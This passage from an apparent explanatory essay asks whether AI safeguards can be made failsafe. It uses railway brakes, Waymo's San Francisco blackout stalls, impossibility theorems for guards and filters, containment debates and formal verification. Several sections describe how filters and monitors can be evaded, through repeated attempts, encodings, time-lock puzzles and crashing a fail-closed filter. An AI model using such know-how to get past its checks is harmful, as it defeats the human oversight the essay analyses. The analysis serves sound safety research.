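# Can AI safeguards be made failsafe, and what does it cost society when they are not?

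## What would it mean for an AI safeguard to be failsafe?

An AI safeguard is any measure meant to stop an artificial intelligence system from causing harm. Some safeguards are built into the system, as when developers train a chatbot to decline requests for help with a weapon. Others are added around it, such as a filter that scans each answer before the user sees it, or a requirement that a person approve a payment before a software agent makes it. Their importance depends on what the system does. A chatbot produces text, and the harm mostly comes later, from what somebody does with the text. An agent that runs commands on a company's servers, or a driverless car, acts on the world directly, often before anyone has checked what it is about to do.

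In everyday speech, "failsafe" means that something cannot fail. Engineers use the word for a weaker and more useful property, which people often confuse with two others.

- A system is *fail-safe* if, when a part fails, the system moves to a condition that does little or no harm. That condition is its *safe state*. For a train it is standing still.
- A safeguard is *foolproof*, or perfect, if it never lets a forbidden act through, whatever the user, the input or the circumstances. (Computability theory rules out a program that judges every other program without error, so this is a lot to ask.)
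- A system is *reliable* if it seldom fails. That is a statement about frequency, and a reliable system may still fail horribly on the rare occasion when it does.

Being fail-safe is different from being reliable. A train whose brakes come on by themselves every other day is fail-safe but unreliable, while a large dam may be extremely reliable but have no harmless way to fail.

### Brakes and engines

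The railway air brake is the standard example of fail-safe design. In the simplest version, the driver sends compressed air down a pipe to push the brakes on, so a burst hose leaves the train with no brakes. In the automatic brake that George Westinghouse invented in the nineteenth century, pressure in the pipe holds the brakes off, and every car carries its own tank of air. When the pipe pressure drops, a valve on each car opens and air from the tank presses the brake shoes against the wheels. Hoses burst as often as before, but when one does, or when the train breaks in two, the train stops without anyone doing anything.

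An aircraft engine cannot be made failsafe in flight. Shutting it off is safe on the runway, but in the air the aircraft needs the thrust, so a failed engine has no safe state. Designers instead make engines that very rarely fail, and they fit more than one, each with its own controls and fuel feed.

Even the air brake is fail-safe only against certain failures. On the night of July 5, 2013, an engineer parked an oil train on a slope above the Quebec town of Lac-Mégantic. He released the automatic brakes and left the train held by seven hand brakes and the locomotives' separate air brake, which needs air pressure to grip. The lead locomotive caught fire, and firefighters shut it down, as railway instructions required. With no engine running, the compressors stopped supplying air, and the pressure leaked away at about one pound per square inch a minute.

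The Transportation Safety Board of Canada's *Railway Investigation Report R13D0054* puts the braking force needed to hold the train at roughly 146,700 pounds. By the time the train began to roll, about an hour after the engine was shut down, the leaking air brake supplied about 97,400 pounds and the hand brakes about 48,600, just short of what was needed. Forty-seven people died. When investigators reproduced the leak on a similar train, the automatic brake never came on because the pressure fell too slowly to trip the valves. Shutting down the engine reduced the danger from the fire but made the brakes less safe. A claim that a system is fail-safe is therefore incomplete unless it specifies which failures and hazards are covered.

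### The safeguards on AI systems

The same two questions apply to each of the main safeguards on AI systems: what is its safe state, and does anything push the system into that state when the safeguard fails?

| Safeguard | How it works | Safe state, if any |
|---|---|---|
| Trained refusal | Developers train the model to decline harmful requests | Declining, but nothing forces it: where the training falls short, the model simply answers |
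| Input and output filters | Separate programs check the request and the answer | Blocking; operators can arrange that a crashed filter blocks everything |
| Action monitor | A program watches an agent's actions and can stop each one | A halt before the next action, provided a half-finished job does no damage |
| Sandbox | The system runs in an isolated environment with no route to outside machines | Isolation; an unnoticed gap leaves no second state to drop into |
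| Access limits | The operator restricts who may use the system and which tools and data it can reach | Denial to anyone without valid credentials, though a stolen credential still works |
| Human approval | The system waits for a person's consent before a risky step | Waiting, where waiting is harmless |
| Shutdown | A person or an automatic trip turns the system off | Off, where nothing depends on the system running |

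Several of these can be fail-safe in much the way Westinghouse's brake is. An operator can set the service to block all traffic if a filter crashes, which engineers call failing closed. The alternative, failing open, keeps the service running without the filter. Neither is right in every case. For example, a door lock that releases when the power fails lets people escape a fire, but it can also let thieves in.

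A crash is easier for an AI safeguard to handle than a wrong judgment, because a crash is detectable. When a filter classes a dangerous answer as harmless and passes it on, it is running normally, and from the outside the error looks the same as a correct decision. Like the slow leak at Lac-Mégantic, and unlike a burst hose, the error doesn't trigger an automatic stop. A designer can set the filter to block whenever its score is uncertain, which helps with borderline cases but not with errors the filter makes with high confidence.

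The mathematician Norbert Wiener argued in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960) that a working off switch is not enough. People control machines by feedback, which means seeing what the machine is doing and correcting it. If the machine runs faster than they can follow, they lack the information to act on, and "we may not know, until too late, when to turn it off." One of his examples is a bottle factory programmed for maximum output. The owner can stop production at any time, but he goes bankrupt on unsold bottles before learning that he should have stopped six months earlier.

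Wiener added that the same sort of trouble arises whenever two controllers work on very different time scales, whichever is faster. He worried mainly about machines that do not wait for people, whereas the machines in San Francisco 65 years later did wait.

### When stopping is not safe

On December 20, 2025, a substation fire cut power to about 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco (Fortune, 2025), and traffic lights went dark over much of the city. Waymo driverless taxis stopped at the dead signals, some in the middle of the intersection, and other drivers swerved around them.

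The software is designed to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, and Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the fleet got through more than 7,000 dark signals that day. In some cases, however, the car asks a remote worker to confirm that it may proceed, and it stands still until the answer comes. Waymo had introduced this step as a precaution in its early days. In the terms of the table, it is human approval with waiting as the safe state, and it seems sensible when one signal is out and an answer comes promptly.

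In a filing to its state regulator, the California Public Utilities Commission, Waymo (2026) described how the arrangement broke down. Some signals were out by noon, but the cars had no notable trouble for hours. At about 5 p.m., the requests rose far above their usual volume and the answers slowed down. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 of its cars were in the affected area at some point, and they made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. Over 96% of those stops ended with the car driving on by itself. Ordinary congestion and erratic drivers caused some of the stops, so the total overstates the effect of the confirmation step. The filing does not break the total down by cause.

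The consequences for other people are clearer. According to a summary by SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, of a hearing that city supervisors held on March 2, 2026, at least three Waymo cars got in the way of emergency services. They delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire that had started the disruption. In at least 63 cases, someone had to come and retrieve the car. (SFCTA also reports more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but it seems to have mistaken the filing's count of stops for a count of cars.) Waymo's representatives declined to say how long the disabled cars had obstructed traffic or how many remote workers the company has per car, so outsiders can't calculate the total harm.

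Each car was doing what its designers intended. The trouble arose because hundreds of them were doing it at once while relying on the same pool of remote workers. According to an analysis from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, some robotaxis were blocking others, so clearing a jam could require freeing particular cars first. That may be difficult for a system that treats each car as independent.

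Waymo made two main changes. A sudden rise in requests about dead signals now sets off an internal alert, and staff can mark a whole region as blacked out. According to ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*, the company's director of product management told the hearing that cars in a marked region don't need to contact remote assistance. Waymo thus dealt with the overloaded safeguard largely by removing it during an outage. That is probably the right choice, given the 7,000 crossings, but it gives up whatever protection the second look provided.

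It also addressed only one of several causes of stalling. On July 4, 2026, Waymo cars were again part of a gridlock, around the holiday fireworks. ABC7 San Francisco's *San Francisco seeks tougher robotaxi rules after Waymo meltdown* (2026) quotes a letter in which Mayor Daniel Lurie said he had reports that the manual overrides meant for public safety crews "did not work as designed." If so, the backup for a bad safe state also failed. By then, California's Department of Motor Vehicles had approved rules requiring companies to answer calls from police and firefighters within 30 seconds, as reported in Zhou's *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited* (2026).

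Soon after the December outage, Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) raised the prospect of hundreds of frozen cars in an earthquake, flood or fire. A mild version of this happened in November 2026, when several robotaxis could not get through flooded streets during a storm and caused traffic jams. Waymo paused its San Francisco service, according to Campbell's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026).

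### Two kinds of error, and what they cost

The same fleet also made the opposite mistake. *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones* (Miller, 2026) described a June recall that followed several incidents in which Waymo cars drove past ramp closures into construction sites. In November, a day before the news of the flooded streets, KTVU's *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'* (2026) reported a state order that Waymo linked to recent encounters with construction zones on Highway 101.

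Every safeguard can fail in these two ways. A *miss* is a harmful output or action that the safeguard lets through, like the drive into the construction site. A *false alarm* is a harmless one that it blocks, like the long wait at an intersection that the car could have crossed. For a chatbot, a miss might be working instructions for a poison, and a false alarm might be a refusal to tell a worried parent which household products are poisonous. A filter that blocks everything has no misses, but keeping both errors low is hard because reducing one usually increases the other.

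Engineers and economists use *expected loss* to compare errors of different kinds. It is the sum of *p*ᵢ × *h*ᵢ over all possible failures, where *p*ᵢ is the probability of failure *i* and *h*ᵢ is the harm it does.

Some invented figures illustrate this at a dark traffic signal. Suppose a car that proceeds without confirmation has a one-in-a-million chance of a crash, and a crash costs $1 million. The expected loss is $1 per crossing. Suppose also that confirmation halves the chance of a crash, which cuts the expected loss to 50 cents, and that on a normal day the wait costs everyone on the road a total of 10 cents. Asking then costs 60 cents in all and is the better policy. If a blackout slows the answers until the average wait costs the people stuck behind the car $5, asking costs $5.50, and the car should go without asking. The software and the chance of a crash are the same in both cases,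 and only the cost of waiting has changed. A designer who had assumed that waiting always costs 10 cents would have had no reason to expect trouble.

The calculation needs probabilities, and how to estimate them depends on whether the threat is an accident or an adversary. Accidents don't target a system's weakest point, so past failure rates are a fair guide to them as long as conditions stay similar. Engineers can therefore estimate the reliability of a brake valve. But a person who wants a chatbot to misbehave can try again after each refusal. If every attempt had an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of success, the probability of at least one success in a thousand attempts would be about 63%. Real attackers do better because they learn from the refusals and concentrate on whatever seems to work. A filter that misses one ordinary request in 10,000 may miss a particular wording every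 time, so its average miss rate is a poor measure of the risk once somebody has found that wording and shared it.

An adversary can also exploit the safe state. If a filter blocks all traffic when it crashes, anyone who can crash it can take down the service, and an operator who chose to fail closed has to count those outages among the losses.

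## Is a perfect safeguard mathematically possible?

Whether a perfect safeguard is possible depends on the rule it has to enforce. A program can enforce a ban on a fixed list of words without error, but no program can do the same for a ban on harmful computer code if the code can be anything. The reason goes back to a 1936 proof by Alan Turing. Researchers have since extended it to computer viruses, chatbots and hypothetical superintelligent machines, and some have claimed much more than the mathematics supports.

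### The halting problem

Some programs finish and others run forever, and it can be very hard to tell which by reading them. For example, a program of a few lines can go through the even numbers from 4 upward and stop when it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. Christian Goldbach conjectured in 1742 that there is no such number, and mathematicians then worked on the question for more than 250 years without settling it, so nobody knew whether the program would ever stop.

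The *halting problem* is to decide, for any program and any input, whether the program eventually stops. Simply running it is no solution, because a program that is still going after a year may stop tomorrow. Turing proved that no program solves the problem. In modern terms, the argument goes like this:

1. Suppose somebody has written a checker that takes the text of any program, together with any input, and always answers correctly either "stops" or "runs forever."
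2. Use the checker to write another program, called Contrary. Given the text of a program P, Contrary runs the checker to find out what P does when its input is its own text. If the answer is "stops," Contrary goes into an endless loop. If the answer is "runs forever," Contrary stops.
3. Run Contrary on its own text. If the checker's answer is "stops," Contrary loops forever, and if the answer is "runs forever," Contrary stops. The checker is wrong either way, so no such checker exists.

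Computer scientists call a yes-or-no question *decidable* if some program answers it correctly for every input in a finite time, and *undecidable* if no program does. Turing's proof shows that every checker fails on some program. A different checker may handle that program correctly, so the proof does not produce a program whose behavior is forever unknowable.

### From halting to harm

Suppose the Goldbach program had one more line at the end that deletes every patient record in a hospital if the search ever stops. The new program is harmful only if Goldbach's conjecture is false. A guard (a program that judges an output before anyone uses it) would have to prove or disprove the conjecture to be sure of judging the new program correctly.

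A guard might get this one program right by luck, but the same trick works with any search. For any program P and input *x*, we can write a new program that runs P on *x* in isolation and then deletes the records. The new program does harm if and only if P stops on *x*. A guard that judged all programs of this form correctly would therefore solve the halting problem, which is impossible. Computer scientists call this kind of argument a *reduction* because it turns every case of a problem known to be unsolvable into a case of the new one.

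The argument also applies to properties other than harm. Henry Gordon Rice proved in 1953 that every property of what programs do is undecidable, unless all programs have the property or none do. *Rice's theorem* covers a program's behavior, not its text, so it's easy to check whether a program contains the word "delete", but no algorithm can determine for every program whether it will ever delete anything.

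People want a safeguard to confirm that a program is harmless. No procedure can do this for every harmless program, because a program that has done nothing wrong so far may still do harm later. Confirming that a harmful program is harmful is easier, since anyone can run it in isolation until it does the harmful thing.

### When an exact guard exists

In *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026) work out what this means for language models. They treat a policy as a set of forbidden texts. A guard reads the prompt and the output, then blocks or passes the output within a finite time. The guard is *exact* if it blocks every forbidden output and passes every permitted one. A guard can trivially meet the first condition by blocking everything, or the second by passing everything.

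Their theorem assumes that the model can emit any finite text, given the right prompt and the right random choices. In that case, an exact guard is possible for every decidable policy and for no other. When the policy is undecidable, any guard at all will misjudge infinitely many outputs. The proof is short:

1. If an algorithm decides which texts are forbidden, that algorithm can serve as the guard, and it is exact.
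2. Conversely, suppose an exact guard exists, and take any text *w*. The guard needs a prompt to go with it, so run the model on every prompt with every sequence of random choices, one after another, until it emits *w*. This search always ends, because the model can emit anything. Give the guard that prompt and *w*. Its verdict is correct, so the search and the guard together form an algorithm that decides the policy.
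3. Suppose the policy is undecidable but some guard errs on only finitely many texts. Somebody could then attach a list of corrections to the guard, and the corrected guard would decide the policy. That is a contradiction, so the errors never run out.

If such a guard never misses a forbidden output, it blocks infinitely many harmless ones, and if it never raises a false alarm, it lets infinitely many forbidden outputs through. A more intelligent guard, such as a language model, has the same limits because it is still a program. Adding randomness does not help either, since Amer and colleagues show that every randomized guard is wrong at least half the time on at least one output.

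The assumption about the model could be weaker. An exact guard against harmful programs is already impossible if the model can emit every search-then-harm program.

| Rule | Can a program enforce it exactly? |
|---|---|
| No output contains a phrase from a fixed list | Yes, by scanning the text |
| No output is a false statement of arithmetic, and every true one passes | No; by Gödel's incompleteness theorem, no program can list all the true ones |
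| No output is a program that would perform a harmful action | No, by the reduction from halting |
| No message leads its recipient to a harmful action | No, if the recipient carries out any encoded program perfectly, which people do not |
| No running program performs an action from a fixed list | Yes, with a monitor that sees every action and can stop it |

### Watching instead of predicting

The last row of the table is the paper's most useful result for anyone building AI agents. In the hospital example, a monitor can let the search run for as long as it likes and block the command to delete the records if the search ends and the program issues it. The monitor doesn't have to predict the command from the program's text, as a guard does, because it can recognize the command when the program issues it. It therefore protects the records without interrupting any harmless program, and nobody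 has to know whether Goldbach was right.

A monitor that blocks harmful actions works only if somebody lists those actions in advance and the monitor can see every action and stop the harmful ones in time. Stopping must also be safe, which it was not for the robotaxis in San Francisco.

A list of actions also doesn't help when the harm is in the content. Sending an email is an ordinary action, so a monitor that must stop emails containing harmful programs has to judge the text before it goes out. Amer and colleagues prove that this monitor faces the same limit as a guard. However, another monitor watching the machine where the recipient runs the program can still catch the harmful command. They conclude that controlling what an agent does at the system's boundary is better than judging in advance the text that requests it.

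### From viruses to superintelligence

Computer security encountered this limit long before AI did. In *Computer Viruses: Theory and Experiments* (1987), Fred Cohen showed that no algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether it is a virus. His argument resembled Turing's. For any virus detector, someone could write a program that runs the detector on itself and spreads only if the detector clears it, so the detector's answer about that program would be wrong. An antivirus industry still developed, selling products that miss some viruses and flag some harmless files.

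*Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016) applies the same reasoning to a hypothetical AI far more intelligent than any human. The paper defines such an AI as containable if some control strategy stops it from acting whenever there is reason to predict harm, and otherwise lets it act. The proof generalizes the program from the hospital example to one that runs an arbitrary computation and then harms people. No algorithm can decide for every such program whether it is harmful.

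That gives a limit on checking all programs. To reach a conclusion about one machine, they also assume that a superintelligence could run any program, on input as complicated as the state of the world. They consider restricting the machine to programs that people can verify, but reject the idea. They argue that such methods suit tasks like train scheduling, but that a machine meant to help with epidemics or poverty could not work under those restrictions.

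The paper drew wide press coverage when a journal published it in 2021, and researchers at Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) responded within weeks. CSER's *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021) accepts the theorem but disputes the conclusions drawn from it. Mathematicians can prove Pythagoras' theorem even though no procedure can settle every mathematical statement. Similarly, engineers can prove things about a particular program they have written even though no procedure can check all programs. Designers could also build an AI so that it does not run arbitrary subroutines. CSER acknowledges that the behavior of complex AI systems may be very hard to predict in practice.

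The reply is logically right. Even the ability to run any program is less of an obstacle than Alfonseca and colleagues suppose. A web browser runs whatever code a page sends it, inside a sandbox meant to keep that code away from the user's files. To check whether the sandbox works, we need to examine only the browser, not predict what every web page will do. The proof by Alfonseca and colleagues also relies on isolation, since it assumes that the computation before the harmful step cannot hurt anyone.

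Their argument about usefulness is stronger. A machine that manages an epidemic must act on the world, and nobody can list in advance every action that would make the epidemic worse. But that difficulty comes from the complexity of the task, and it would remain even if the halting problem were solvable.

### What the theorems leave open

Real language models stop at a length limit, so they can produce only a finite number of texts, and a table with the right verdict for each would be an exact guard. Amer and colleagues acknowledge this. The table would be impractical, though, because a model that chooses from 100,000 word fragments at each step has 10^5,000 possible outputs of 1,000 fragments. The right verdict would also be very hard to determine for some short texts, such as the Goldbach program with its extra line.

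Still, hard cases can sometimes be solved when there are finitely many of them. Alfonseca and colleagues show how quickly prediction becomes difficult by describing a contest to find the tiny idealized computer that writes the most symbols before it stops. Among machines with five internal states, the record holder ran for 47,176,870 steps. At the time of their paper, about 40 other five-state machines seemed to run forever, but nobody had proved it. In 2024 an online collaboration called the Busy Beaver Challenge finished determining which five-state machines stop, with a computer-checked proof. It developed methods that worked for these machines, although no general method for the halting problem can exist.

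Restricting the programs a model may write also helps. If every permitted program is certain to finish within a number of steps that can be calculated from its text, a guard can run each one in isolation and see what it does. More ambitiously, engineers can design a whole system so that proving it safe is feasible, although how far this works for modern AI is a separate question.

The theorems also set no minimum on how often a guard goes wrong in ordinary use. Even infinitely many errors can be rare in practice if they fall on texts that hardly ever come up. Amer and colleagues prove that for any fixed pattern of use and any error rate above zero, there is a guard that has no misses and raises false alarms less often than that rate. It passes the permitted texts on a long enough list of common outputs and blocks everything else. The proof does not show how to build this guard, and for an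 undecidable policy no single algorithm can turn every list into the right guard. The result also assumes a fixed pattern of use, which attackers do not keep to.

### Limits on practical filters

Several papers look for limits that apply to filters on actual chatbots, each with its own assumptions.

*LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) applies Rice's theorem to outputs that are programs, then proves a separate result for outputs of limited length. The second proof assumes that the model can rewrite its answer in any reversible code the user asks for, that the filter's operator does not know which codes the user can undo, and that an encoded version of a forbidden text is itself forbidden if the user can decode it. For any text, however harmless it seems, some reversible code turns a forbidden text into exactly that text, so the operator cannot rule out that the user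 will decode it into something forbidden. The policy must therefore forbid everything or nothing.

The proof works only because the policy depends on what the reader knows. In an extreme case, a code could turn a complete set of weapon instructions into the words "good morning." To decode this, the reader would need a codebook that already contained the instructions, and so would learn almost nothing from the greeting. Amer and colleagues avoid the problem by treating the policy as a fixed set of texts. Ordinary ciphers do pose a real difficulty, because a filter cannot judge the meaning of text it cannot read. Glukhov and colleagues conclude that operators should treat censorship as a security problem and use measures such as access controls and user monitoring. They also note that the result does not apply to a system limited to pre-approved outputs, though such a system is considerably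 less useful.

Even where an exact filter exists, it may take too long to run. In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) prove that for any sufficiently varied source of innocent prompts, there is a model, and a source of harmful prompts for it, that no filter running much faster than the model can tell from the innocent ones. Their proof uses time-lock puzzles, a cryptographic way to hide a message so that it is quick to lock but takes a set amount of computation to open. The model has enough time to open the puzzle, but the filter doesn't.

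Filtering the outputs instead does not always help. For any model, it is possible to construct another of similar speed, and a standard of harm, such that no efficient filter can tell the new model's harmful outputs from the original model's outputs. This holds even for filters that run longer than the model. Both results assume that time-lock puzzles are secure.

Ball and colleagues conclude that filters outside a model cannot make it safe, and that intelligence cannot be separated from judgment. However, they prove only that some models defeat all such filters, and they acknowledge that the model they construct for the prompt result is contrived. They answer that contrived flaws tend to become real. In 2016, attackers stole more than $60 million on the Ethereum blockchain by exploiting a weakness that people had regarded as a theoretical curiosity. This is a good reason not to rely on a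 small, fast filter alone, but it is weak evidence about how often filters fail on models that nobody designed to defeat them. The theorems also do not cover safeguards that use the model's internal workings.

In April 2026, Bhatt, Munshi and colleagues (2026), in *The Defense Trilemma*, considered a safeguard that rewrites prompts before the model receives them. They prove that it cannot have all three of these properties:

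- It is *continuous*, meaning that similar prompts get similar rewrites.
- It *preserves utility*, meaning that it leaves safe prompts unchanged.
- It is *complete*, meaning that every prompt is safe after rewriting.

The proof gives each prompt a danger score that varies smoothly, and counts a prompt as safe if its score is below some threshold. It also assumes that the prompts form a connected space, with no gaps between safe and unsafe regions. Some series of safe prompts therefore gets closer and closer to a prompt whose score is exactly at the threshold. The safeguard leaves every prompt in the series unchanged. Because the safeguard is continuous, it must also leave the borderline prompt unchanged, even though that prompt does not count as safe.

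The theorem is correct, and Bhatt and colleagues have checked it by computer, but it covers very little. It guarantees only that a borderline prompt gets through. To show that clearly unsafe prompts also survive, they must assume that the danger score rises steeply near the borderline one. Text also has gaps, since nothing lies halfway between one word and the next. Their version for finite sets of prompts proves only that a complete safeguard must sometimes turn two different prompts into the same one. A filter that replaces every dangerous prompt with the same harmless message does this without harming anyone. By their own account, their results do not rule out blocklists, filters that reject prompts, output filters, human review or safety training, which together make up most of the safeguards in use.

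In *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, Vassilev (2025), of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, makes the broader claim that some harmful prompts will evade any set of guardrails. This does not follow from the paper's argument, which adapts a version of Gödel's theorem about statements of the form "no program shorter than *n* bits can produce this prompt." When *n* is large, such statements can be true but impossible to prove, but a filter does not need to prove such a statement to block a prompt. For example, a ban on all prompts containing a certain word covers infinitely many prompts, as the theorem requires, and a simple scan enforces it perfectly.

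### Does it follow that AI cannot be controlled?

In *On Controllability of AI*, Yampolskiy (2020) argues that the problem of controlling AI has no solution. In his view, people can hope for safer AI at best, and anything less than 100% safety is not enough where human survival is at stake. He focuses on the worst case, a superintelligence that keeps improving itself, and grants that a tic-tac-toe program is fully controllable.

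The proof of uncontrollability relies on a paradox. Haider's *The Impossibility of AI Containment* retells a version in which someone gives an AI the order "Disobey this order." If the AI obeys, it disobeys, and if it disobeys, it obeys. No machine can therefore carry out every possible order literally, so total control of that kind is impossible.

This is true, but it has little to do with AI. *Impossibility Results in AI* (Brcic and Yampolskiy, 2021), a later survey, describes the conditions of the proof as "degenerate." The survey points out that the proof covers only orders carried out literally, and that it applies equally to humans, including a person's control over himself. It leaves open whether people could control an AI that interprets orders with common sense, such as a car that pulls over at the first safe place when told to stop.

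Brcic and Yampolskiy conclude that absolute guarantees of safety are unattainable but probabilistic ones are possible. However, an exact monitor does give an absolute guarantee if its assumptions hold. Brcic and Yampolskiy are right that no proof can guarantee those assumptions. For example, a proof about a monitor cannot rule out a hardware fault that switches the monitor off.

Yampolskiy's other premise, that partial safety is worthless when the stakes are existential, is not a mathematical result. Cutting the chance of a catastrophe from one in 10 to one in 10,000 cuts the expected loss a thousandfold. Someone may reasonably think one in 10,000 is still too high for anyone to build the system, but that is a judgment about acceptable risk. Haider accepts much the same impossibility arguments but concludes that people should tolerate a small error rate and put their resources into detecting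 and limiting the damage.

In *The Alignment Trap*, Yao (2025) goes further, presenting a paradox and five supposed mathematical barriers to safe AI. The paradox is that developers use machine learning because they cannot write down all the rules of the real world, yet making the resulting system safe would require examples that only a complete list of those rules could provide. This overlooks safeguards that do not need such a list. For example, a monitor that forbids an agent from deleting records has to recognize only one command, whatever situation the agent is in.

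One barrier is the claim that safe settings of a neural network have zero volume among all possible settings, so training will almost certainly never find them. The proof assumes that a network's safety margin changes continuously with its settings. If so, a network with some margin to spare stays safe under every sufficiently small change, and the safe settings around it fill a region with positive volume, which contradicts the claim. Yao also reports that 186 of 50,000 randomly chosen simple policies (0.372%) met the paper's safety threshold. Yao presents this as support, but a random sample would almost never hit a set of zero volume even once.

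Yao also claims that for any list of alignment techniques, some system defeats them all. But Yao's definition of a technique allows replacing the system with one that always gives a safe default answer. No system can defeat that technique, although the replacement is useless. Yao only briefly sketches arguments for two more of the barriers: that safety rules take up more information than any network can store, and that training for capability works against safety.

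The best of the five is about how hard it is to check that a system is safe. Suppose a system takes *m* yes-or-no inputs, and so has 2^*m* possible input combinations. Yao proves that checking whether the system is safe on all of them is as hard as checking whether a logical formula is true in every case, a standard example of a hard problem. The proof also allows for a small error rate, but only below 2^−*m*, which is less than one bad combination.

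Yao then argues that society will demand error rates of about one in a billion from powerful AI, and that checking whether any sufficiently complex system meets this demand is infeasible. But the proof covers that error rate only for systems with 29 or fewer inputs. These have at most about 537 million input combinations, so a computer can try them all. With 30 or more inputs, one in a billion is above 2^−*m*, so the proof does not apply, and random tests can estimate the error rate, although it would take billions of them.

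## Can safety be proved for a narrower system or task?

Although no procedure can check every program, engineers can prove that a particular program obeys a particular rule, and they have done so for compilers, operating systems and small neural networks. In this method, called *formal verification*, they write a *specification*, which states in a formal language what the program must do. They then build a mathematical proof that the program meets the specification for every input, including inputs that no tester would try. A proof checker, itself a fairly small program, rejects the proof if any step is wrong.

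The best-known example is seL4, an operating-system kernel. A kernel controls which programs can use which parts of the memory, so one bug in it can undo every other protection on the computer. By 2009, proving seL4's 8,700 lines of code correct had taken 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof, or about half a day's work per line of code (Kleppmann, *Prediction*, 2025). From 2012 to 2017, the US defense research agency DARPA ran a project that built verified flight software, including some for a crewed helicopter. Expert attackers could not break it (Ammann, *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone*, 2026).

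A kernel's specification describes what happens inside a computer. The harm from an AI system that runs a power grid or designs a drug happens outside the computer, so a safety proof has to cover those outside effects to be of much use.

### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, set out how it might. Their case begins with the weakness of testing. Testers can find failures but cannot show that none are left, and attackers go on looking after the testers have stopped. ChatGPT went through months of evaluation, and users got around its safeguards within a day of its release. The paper compares this with bridge-building in the 1870s, when about a quarter of new bridges collapsed within the decade. Better theory later helped bring the rate below 0.4% per decade. (The comparison supports theory in general more than it supports formal proof,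 since bridge engineers rely on calculations with generous safety margins.)

A guaranteed safe system, as they define it, has three parts besides the AI:

- The *world model* is a mathematical description of how the AI's outputs affect its surroundings.
- The *safety specification* states, in the terms of that model, which effects are acceptable.
- The *verifier* produces a proof that the system meets the specification in the model, or a proven upper limit on the probability that it does not.

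Suppose an AI proposes a schedule for a country's power stations. The world model would contain the equations that relate the stations' output to the load on each line, with a range of possible demand. The specification might be that the chance of any line overheating stays below one in a million. If the verifier can prove that the proposed schedule meets this specification, the operators use it. Otherwise, they use a schedule made the ordinary way. Nobody has to understand how the AI arrived at its proposal. The verifier can reject any schedule it fails to prove safe, so the only mistake it can itself make is to reject a safe one.

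The world model doesn't have to predict everything, either. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, by one of the paper's co-authors, gives the example of a temperature. A model might only place it below 50 degrees, but a proof can rely on that bound if it is true. Similarly, the model can allow for a set of things people might do, and the verifier then has to show that the system is safe under each of them.

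Dalrymple and colleagues grade world models and specifications by how much safety each would give. For world models, level 0 means having none, level 1 is a black-box simulator, and level 3 is a model that human experts have fully audited. At level 5, the highest, no model is needed because the specification holds in every possible world. Specifications run from level 0 to level 7, which would capture everything that humans might want in every context. Useful examples already exist at the modest levels, such as proofs that a robot avoids collisions, but no one has come near level 7.

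Two of the co-authors, Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro, have made a stronger claim. In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark argues that a safeguard against a superintelligent adversary should make the harm physically impossible, because no machine can break the laws of physics, however clever it is. Checking a proof is far easier than finding one, and a complete proof checker can fit in 350 lines of Python, so people would not need to trust the AI that wrote the proof.

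Tegmark proposes extracting the algorithm that an opaque AI system has learned and rewriting it as ordinary code. His group trained a small network to add binary numbers, converted it to Python automatically, and proved that the code adds any two numbers correctly. He calls this a toy example, and it is an unusually favorable one because addition, unlike a harmless conversation, already had an exact definition.

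### Proofs about neural networks, and ways around them

Researchers have proved properties of neural networks directly when the networks are small. One version of ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for drones, uses 45 networks of 300 neurons each to choose between flying on and turning. In 2017 Guy Katz and colleagues proved properties of dozens of these networks, for example that the network never outputs "clear" when another aircraft is close, straight ahead and approaching.

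Each neuron in these networks passes on its input if it is positive and otherwise outputs zero. Once we fix which neurons are on and which are off, the network reduces to linear formulas that a computer can check. But 300 neurons have 2^300 on-off patterns, or about 10^90, so the tool rules out huge groups at once and splits into cases only where it must. In the annual competition for such tools, some of the networks are image classifiers with millions of parameters, but the tools usually check whether small changes to one given picture can alter the answer, and a proof for one picture does not carry over to another.

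Chatbots are much larger still. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a widely used software-testing library, argues in *Formal Verification is Overrated* that even a model with a few billion parameters is far beyond what verification tools can handle. Treating the computer's rounded numbers as exact would make the problem easier, but Hatfield-Dodds considers conclusions reached that way irrelevant because real networks have rounding bugs.

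This is a good objection to verifying the network itself, but engineers can often avoid having to do that by letting a simple, verified controller override the complicated one. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* describes a version called black-box simplex, in which nobody proves that the advanced controller is safe. Before each step, the system checks only that the backup controller could still recover if it took over afterward.

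A car traveling at 20 meters per second, with brakes that can slow it by 5 meters per second every second, needs 20² / (2 × 5) = 40 meters to stop. A neural network proposes an action every half-second. If it proposes holding that speed with 60 meters of clear road ahead, the car would have 50 meters left at the next decision, which is enough to stop, so the system allows it. With 45 meters, the car would have only 35 left, so a backup controller brakes at once and the car stops with 5 meters to spare. However bad the network's proposals were, the car would not hit a stationary obstacle.

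On ice, the brakes might slow the car by only 2 meters per second every second, and it would need 100 meters to stop. The proof would still be valid, but its premise about braking would be false. The specification can also leave something out. For example, a robotaxi blocking an ambulance in San Francisco still satisfies "never drive into anything." Finally, the method needs a backup that can reach a safe state, which is harder to arrange for an aircraft than for a car.

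### Proofs have become much cheaper

Formal verification has been rare because having experts write the proofs by hand was expensive. In 2026, AI agents took over much of that work.

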